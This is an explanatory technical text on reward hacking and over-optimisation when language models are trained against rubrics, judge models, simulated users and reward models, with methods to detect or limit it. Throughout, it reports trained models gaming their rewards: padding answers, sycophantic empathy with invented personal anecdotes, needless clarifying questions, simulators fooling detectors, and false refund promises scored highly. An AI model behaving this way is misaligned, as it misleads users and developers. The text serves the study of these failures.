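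The researchers suggest that the rubrics caused the decline by mostly rewarding answers for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as naming a symptom, adding a disclaimer or using a certain style. Another 8.6% went to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

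This evidence is correlational. Answers to a given question that met more of the criteria for what to include also tended to make more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Testing this explanation directly would require training models on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to avoiding errors and padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the same kind of reversal to adding up criteria separately, and both explanations could be right.

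### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three leading models on every criterion throughout training takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy being trained. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then remove the rubric and calculate the probability the policy assigns to those same answers.

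gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. If training raises the first average to −0.65 and doesn't change the second, the gap narrows to −0.15. The policy has then become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if the rubric were in its prompt. When the gap stops narrowing, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

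In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score peaked. The gap is a useful signal only if the answers written with the rubric don't also get worse. In medicine, the panel's average score for those answers stayed between 75% and 83%. The untrained model scored 75% when it could read the rubric, while the model trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% without it.

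Stopping at the right time had a modest benefit. For the three sizes of medical model trained with the weak judge, using the gap to decide when to stop gave panel scores at most 0.13% lower than the best possible stopping point. Using the training reward instead gave scores 0.45 to 1.81% lower.

The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The model was still learning the rubric, including its tendency to reward long, complete answers.

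### Whether a panel of models can be the reference

All of these measurements except the gap depend on the panel. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each field. The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying passes and failures and has a maximum of 100.

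The best judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts grading the same answers agreed with a macro-F1 of 81.3, and the best judges scored about 80 against the experts. *LexRubric* (2026) found that a judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria.

The gap between the strong and weak judges is much smaller when they are scored against expert labels than against the panel. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 against the experts, the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge still ranks higher, but its 92% agreement with the panel may partly come from mistakes they share. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these judges, so agreement could be lower on answers that a policy has learned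 to make convincing.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, then

effective number of independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

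The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using different companies' models barely helped, because errors correlated almost as strongly between model families as within them. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

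People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, and grading a precise criterion may be easier. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on instruction-following criteria. When all four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. Counting only unanimous rejections, as the exploitation rate does, therefore seems sensible. A developer with a limited budget for human experts could have them settle the disputed verdicts and check a random sample of the unanimous ones for shared mistakes.

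Panels are less reliable at judging overall quality. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority of three judges agreed with the majority of three experts on which answer was better only 69.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.30), though the sample was just 100 examples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores differed from human ratings more than another person's did, and that this gap was more than twice as large on subjective rubrics. The Scale AI panel is therefore better evidence that the weak judge passed unmet criteria than that the trained model's answers were worse overall.

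A panel's agreement with people also depends on who those people are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two existing sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. The shop would need to check its judge's scores on whether an offer is allowed against those of staff who know the refund rules, and its scores on whether an apology sounds sincere against those of customers.

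## Rewarding whole conversations with simulated users

Even a judge that agrees with both staff and customers can reward the wrong reply if it scores each reply on its own. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes, "Please cancel my order." The assistant can guess and cancel the newer one, or ask which order the customer means. A judge that scores only this reply may well give the cancellation 8 out of 10 and the question 5, because the question hasn't resolved the request yet.

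If the customer meant the older order and the assistant cancels the newer one, the customer complains, and the assistant has to apologize, cancel the older order and reinstate the newer one. Suppose this takes the assistant five replies in all, while asking first takes two and guessing correctly takes one. If the guess is right with probability q, guessing takes 1 + 4 × (1 − q) replies on average, so asking is quicker whenever q is below 75%. A good reward would teach the assistant to ask this customer which order they meant, but not to ask a customer who has only one open order.

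### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built such a reward with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. They gave GPT-4o-mini a goal, such as getting an article written, and told it to pursue that goal as a typical user would. To score one reply, they let the assistant and the simulator continue the conversation for a few turns, scored the result, and averaged over several such continuations:

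reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The task success score compares the final product with a reference, such as the original article or the correct solution to a problem. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. A judge rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply first asked about such choices. A helpfulness judge rated the code higher. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the questions, especially when it covered two or three future turns, and the conversation that began with questions ended in code that passed every test.

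Credit assignment means deciding which replies deserve credit for how a conversation went. Looking ahead from each reply does this directly, but every reply then needs its own simulated continuations. Scoring the whole conversation once and giving every reply that score takes less compute. However, a bad guess then gets credit if the assistant recovers later, and training needs many conversations to average out such accidents. Developers can also score every turn and average the scores. If the wrong cancellation scores 8 and the next four replies score 2, 4, 6 and 9, the mean is 5.8, while a question that scores 5 followed by a correct cancellation that scores 9 averages 7. Averaging works only if the scores drop once the mistake becomes apparent.

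### CollabLLM with real users

Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, then had 201 people write documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. Each person got the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model, CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one, which often asked unnecessary questions. The time saved is stronger evidence of improvement than the satisfaction figure, which has the usual weaknesses of user ratings.

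Training also made the assistant ask for clarification when it didn't need to. A version trained on coding tasks asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but it answered only 72.3% of clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. Some participants in the writing study complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

### Prompted and trained simulators

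Whether an assistant learns to ask for missing information depends on how the simulated users behave. If they always give their order number in the first message, the assistant never needs to ask for it. The usual simulator is an assistant model instructed to play a user, and such models tend to be too clear and cooperative. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that two such simulators revealed 70 to 77% of their task in the first message, compared with 56% for real users.

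Simulated users make the assistant's job look easier than it is. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users but 82.4 to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user.

The alternative is to fine-tune a model on the users' side of real conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulator. The table shows how often each trained copy beat the untrained assistant, first on WildBench, where language models use checklists to judge responses to real requests, and then in writing sessions with people.

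| Simulator used in training | WildBench | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

With 283 participants, the 50.6% is indistinguishable from no improvement. Developers could not have seen this from the training reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 88.5 when talking to that simulator, but 72.9 when talking to the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5. Developers should therefore test an assistant on simulators it hasn't trained with. A larger simulator model helped only when it was fine-tuned, raising the WildBench figure to 75.0%.

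CollabLLM also used a prompted simulator, yet real users benefited. One possible reason is that its reward compared the final product with a reference, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges. A reference limits how much an assistant can gain by exploiting the simulator's habits. However, CollabLLM started from a larger model, which could also explain the difference.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, also called MIMESIS, to show 13 habits of real users, such as changing requirements midway and not answering clarifying questions. They then used it to train agents and tested them on eight kinds of task, three of which were not used in training, with nine other simulators playing the user. These agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with each of the nine simulators.

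They raised the average to 31.1 by giving credit to individual words within each reply. MIMESIS writes down the user's private thoughts before each message. A coaching model reads the thoughts and the message, then writes a note on how the agent could have improved its previous reply. Training then gives extra weight to the words in that reply that the note makes more probable. No real users tried these agents, so this is weaker evidence than the study by Suh and colleagues.

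### Who should give the score

Suh and colleagues had two outside judges read each conversation along with the user's goal, which the assistant couldn't see. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) at Google instead trained a simulator to rate every reply from 1 to 5 before writing the user's next message. They trained a small assistant with different combinations of simulator and score, then measured how many WildBench checklist items it met.

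| Simulator | Source of the score | Items met |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Trained on messages and ratings | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Trained on messages and ratings | Simulator | 41.4% |

The differences between the trained assistants are small, and results varied by up to about one point when the researchers resampled the same assistant's answers. The clearer benefit is that, with the simulator that gives ratings, dropping the outside judge cut training computation by more than half. The choice of simulator mattered less here than in Suh and colleagues' work, perhaps because all these conversations, including those with the prompted simulator, began with a real user's message.

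The simulated users' ratings are only a rough guide to what people think. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the trained simulators' scores correlated with the users' own at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators. The trained simulators had learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses about what users thought, based on logs of real conversations, rather than from real ratings.

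The researchers also told Gemini to consider only things a user could notice. That makes the simulated user more realistic but the reward worse, because errors that real users miss then don't lower the ratings. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users even rewarded advice that harmed them. An outside judge that knows the refund rules can give a false promise a lower rating, so for a shop it seems worth the extra computation.

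### Whether a simulated emotion is verifiable

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained an assistant to comfort people, using what they call verifiable emotion rewards. Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3, which plays the user, reasons through how that person would react and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the score at the end of the conversation, divided by 100.

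Training raised the average final score of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and mathematical ability hardly changed. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what raises the scores DeepSeek-V3 gives.

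The researchers call the score verifiable and deterministic because it follows from explicit reasoning about the user's personality, goals and conversation. Anyone using the same model, prompt and settings, with no randomness in sampling, could reproduce the score. But this would confirm only that DeepSeek-V3 produced it, not that anyone would feel comforted. A program that checks an answer to 17 × 24 against 408, by contrast, confirms whether the assistant did the task. The score is therefore an unverifiable reward, in the ordinary sense of the word, that comes from a judge.

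The evidence that the score reflects human feelings comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulator. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the score and a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of human clients, using the thoughts it had written for the simulated users, so the correlation mainly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

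In a more informative check, four annotators read 100 conversation extracts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with each other 78.5% of the time. This suggests the simulator usually gets the direction right, but the check didn't test the size of the change, which also affects the reward. The annotators were also guessing about fictional users, and nobody compared the score with how a real person felt after having the conversation.

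Even a perfect measure of mood could reward the wrong behaviour. During training, praise and what the researchers call deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Their definition of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to invent. Such replies may please users without helping them, like those of the chatbot that took people's side in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

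Training with more reserved and demanding simulated users lowered the best assistant's score from 79.2 to 66.4. Even when tested on those demanding users, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the assistant trained on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the demanding users gave too little encouragement for the model to learn what worked.

### How simulators and judges are exploited

Training a simulator requires a reward too, and the simulator can exploit it. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the person's real words and scored how similar the meaning was and how much of the information it included. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model had learned to:

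- write far too much
- reaffirm details that the speakers had already settled
- ask needless clarifying questions
- put several alternative replies in brackets
- repeat recent lines word for word.

Several of these tricks make it more likely that something in the reply matches what the person said. Annotators who compared the model's lines with the real ones preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time and never preferred a line from a judge-trained model. Letting the model reason before replying raised the judge's scores further but made the model even worse at predicting real replies.

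The researchers tried filters and a length-based reward, which stopped some of the simpler tricks. But the model found others, so a developer may have to keep revising the penalties during training. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool than the small judge, but cost too much to use in training.

The successful approach dropped the judge and trained the model to make the person's real words more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on those words raised the model's win rate in comparisons to 47.25%. Rewarding reasoning that made them more probable raised it to 49.75%, which means the model's lines were about as good as the human ones.

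Gul and colleagues at Microsoft ran into a similar problem when they rewarded a simulator for sounding natural. They trained a small classifier to tell real users' messages from simulated ones and rewarded the simulator for fooling it. Within 75 steps, the simulator learned to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The table gives the share of conversations that fooled at least one of three separate detectors, and the share that were valid, meaning they also covered the task, ended properly and met basic quality checks.

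| Reward for sounding natural | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Rating from a judge | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Rewarding naturalness with a fixed classifier or a judge worked worse than not rewarding it at all. Retraining the classifier raised the share of valid conversations to more than three times that of the best earlier simulator (14.1%), though it was still far below that of real users (80.2%). The simulator's conversations also kept some recognisable patterns. Detectors trained to recognise one particular simulator gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning.

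A simulator can also go wrong when its reward depends on making the assistant fail. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trained a simulated bank customer to mislead a support agent about what it wanted, and trained the agent to handle this. The simulated customer sometimes began to act as the bank's agent, and firmer instructions reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. After training, the support agent chose the right tool in all 12 test scenarios, up from 75%, but still failed a third of them for other reasons.

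A user simulator can be trained on conversation logs because they record what real users said next. The same logs are less useful for training the assistant, because the replies they contain came from an earlier assistant and may not have been good.

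## Limiting how far the assistant is optimised against a fixed reward

Rewards from annotators, rubrics and simulated users all contain errors, and training against them for too long can make the answers worse. A developer who keeps the reward fixed therefore has to decide how far to optimise against it.

### The measured curve

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall would normally require people to judge answers from every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

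The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

Here a sets how fast quality rises at first and b sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. Each method has its own values of a and b, which the paper calls α and β. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

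| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

True reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and is back at its starting level at 54.6. Under this formula, true reward always returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of a and b. The curve is fairly flat at the top. At twice the best KL divergence, the assistant still has 92% of the maximum gain, so a developer doesn't have to find the peak exactly.

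For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They warn against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since the latter moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement.

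### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model mainly lowers b. In the example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

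Random noise in the proxy can't by itself make true quality fall. If the proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

They found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which optimisation amounts to picking the best of many random answers. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

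gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify a KL budget only about 2.3 higher. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by just 37%.

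In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M, though ln M fitted nearly as well. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. However, they used best-of-n and a simulated version of KL-penalised training, so the exact budget may not carry over to real reinforcement learning.

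Quality can also rise and then fall when the reward comes from a judge model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a small model to write stories, with a judge repeatedly choosing between two of its latest attempts. They measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. When the writer was trained with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, its Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the larger judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time.

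With an untrained judge of the same size, the writer peaked lower but finished slightly higher, at 542. A better judge can therefore produce a worse assistant if training runs too long. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs of stories but led to higher peaks in seven of eight comparisons. The large judge also answered without reasoning, which may have favoured the judges that did the same. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

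All these experiments use a "gold" model's scores as the measure of true quality. They show how far the proxy differs from the gold model, but they can't detect whether the gold model itself matches what people need. If a shop's gold model didn't account for the refund rules, measured quality would rise as the assistant made more false promises about refunds.

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

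Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, regardless of the size of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would, but it didn't improve the answers at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

A penalty that is too weak leaves a lot to gain. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but made a judge prefer the trained model's answers more often. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why weak penalties are so risky. Under ideal training, an error in an answer's reward multiplies the answer's weight by

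exp(error ÷ β)

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, this factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25.

The same mathematics lets a developer compare penalties before training. The developer samples answers from the starting model, scores them with both the proxy and a trusted measure, and calculates how the trusted score would change if each answer's probability were multiplied by exp(proxy reward ÷ β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues usually needed fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt for a stable estimate of the reward gain, but more when the penalty was weak. That is too many for human experts to score, so the trusted measure would probably have to be a reference judge.

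The estimate describes the best possible training, which real algorithms don't reach. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A KL budget that works for one model may also be wrong for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, in training without a KL penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL divergences that a smaller and a larger model reached without immediate collapse.

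Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can give no protection when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose ordinary answers score about 0, but the starting model occasionally writes a worthless answer that the reward model scores at t. If training raises the share of such answers to 10 ÷ t, the average reward rises by 10. The KL penalty depends on how rare these answers were before training. In the table, their starting probability is 1 ÷ t² in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

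| Score t | New share of replies | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer answers with more extreme scores. Nearly all its replies stay the same, so their true quality doesn't improve. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 10, and the penalty works as intended.

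Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the models scored too highly. Putting the best string they found into 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The errors described so far aren't independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers errs most on confidently wrong ones. A KL penalty also does little to correct bad behaviour already present in the starting model.

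### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping does not require changing the reward, but the developer needs a way to tell when quality has peaked. The training reward is a poor indicator because it usually keeps rising after that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method from earlier work on constrained training. The developer trains several times without a KL penalty, plots the gold score against the proxy score, and notes the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall. The lowest of these proxy scores becomes the limit for later runs. This method requires several training runs, and the developer has to measure the limit again for each new reward model.

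A reference judge can also score saved versions of the assistant throughout a single run. Because the curve is flat near the top, checking every few dozen steps may be enough, as long as the developer keeps the earlier versions. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed the self-internalisation gap, which gives a stopping signal without a reference judge.

Early stopping only helps if quality rises before it falls. With the summed medical criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell so early in training that stopping would have preserved little of it.

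In best-of-n, sampling fewer answers is the equivalent of stopping early. Another option, which Wang and colleagues recommend in their survey, is to limit how much the proxy reward influences the choice among the candidates. For example, a shop could subtract points from candidates that the starting model was very unlikely to write.

### Averaging several reward models

If one reward model happens to overrate an answer, others may not, so an ensemble combines the scores of several. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the gold-model set-up, with encouraging results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues then tested it on human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and got more mixed results.

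Researchers pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning made the answers less like their training data.

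The researchers combined the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the models disagree. Taking the minimum generally worked less well. The Bradley–Terry formula allows each reward model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by any constant, so the researchers first had to train the models to keep their scores centred near zero. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

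Even the best ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual consistency. In each case, every member of the ensemble had the same error, so averaging couldn't remove it.

One can write each member's score as

score = true reward + shared bias + the member's own error

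Averaging n reward models divides the typical size of their independent errors by √n but leaves their shared bias unchanged. Suppose the true value of the honest offer to the customer with the broken parcel is 7 out of 10, and that of the false promise of an instant refund is 3. All the reward models learned from annotators who didn't check the refund rules, so the models overrate the promise by 5 points on average. Each model also makes an independent error on each reply, with a standard deviation of 2.

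| Reward models averaged | Chance of scoring the false promise higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 100 | almost 100% |

When the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them makes the wrong answer score highest more reliably, because averaging cancels the individual errors that sometimes hid the bias. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help, because the models agree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general result that, as an ensemble grows, the assistant trained on it converges to the one that the average reward would produce, with any shared bias intact.

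Weight averaging is a version of the same idea that uses less compute. The developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point and averages their parameters, so only one model has to run during training. But because the models share a starting point, they lack the diversity of separately pre-trained models, which worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Limiting the reward itself

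A developer can also change the reward so that extreme scores stop paying. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have an upper bound, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with a reference answer from the starting model:

training reward = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the new answer and the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the training reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising the gap between the scores from 0 to 2 increases the training reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so training does little to push the policy towards very high scores.

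They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and compared PAR with other remedies. The middle column below gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column gives the score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Remedy | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Keep scores within one standard deviation of their running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
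| Separate output for length | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescale scores between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Limits that follow a running mean may have failed because they rise along with the scores. The separate length output failed even though it addresses a known bias, so removing one bias from a reward model doesn't make it safe to optimise without limit.

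The table exaggerates PAR's advantage because it compares the models after a full pass through the data, when several had collapsed. A developer who stopped each run at its best point would see much smaller differences, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for peak quality. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer. The reward also levels off during that period, so the developer can tell when to stop.

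PAR had less effect with GRPO. The researchers think this is because PPO relies on a second network to predict rewards, which GRPO doesn't have, and extreme scores make those predictions unstable. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it calculates advantages, which stretches flattened rewards out again. If four answers beat the reference by 8, 9, 10 and 11 points, their PAR rewards differ by only about 0.0003, but their advantages still range from −1.65 to +0.91. A GRPO variant without this division would preserve more of the flattening.

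PAR also keeps the reward model's ranking of answers to the same prompt. If the reward model scores the false promise above the honest offer, so does PAR, and best-of-n picks the same answer with or without it.

### Constraints in place of weighted sums

Another option is to optimise one quality while requiring others to stay above a minimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, in which training maximises a primary reward with a KL penalty and each further reward has a minimum threshold. A shop could maximise helpfulness while keeping average factual precision at or above 0.95.

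The usual way to do this is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each constraint into a term with an adjustable weight:

helpfulness + λ × (precision − 0.95)

Whenever precision is below 0.95, the algorithm raises λ, which gives precision more weight. Once precision is above the threshold, λ falls, possibly to zero. The penalty for a false statement therefore rises until the assistant meets the requirement, whereas in a weighted sum it is fixed.

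A constraint can also cap the proxy reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes a version in which training aims to reach the proxy score at which quality is known to peak, with no benefit from exceeding it, while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

A constraint on an average doesn't protect every customer. An average precision of 0.95 could mean that every reply contains a small error, or that one reply in twenty is entirely invented. To prevent something like an unauthorised refund, checking each reply is safer. The policy can also exploit the measure used in a constraint, just as it can exploit a reward.

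### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) seems to avoid the problem, because it trains the assistant on comparisons without first building a reward model. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, it minimises

loss = log(1 + exp(−β × (c − r)))

where c is the logarithm of how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and r is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The assistant's own probabilities act as a reward model, and β again controls how closely it stays to the starting model.

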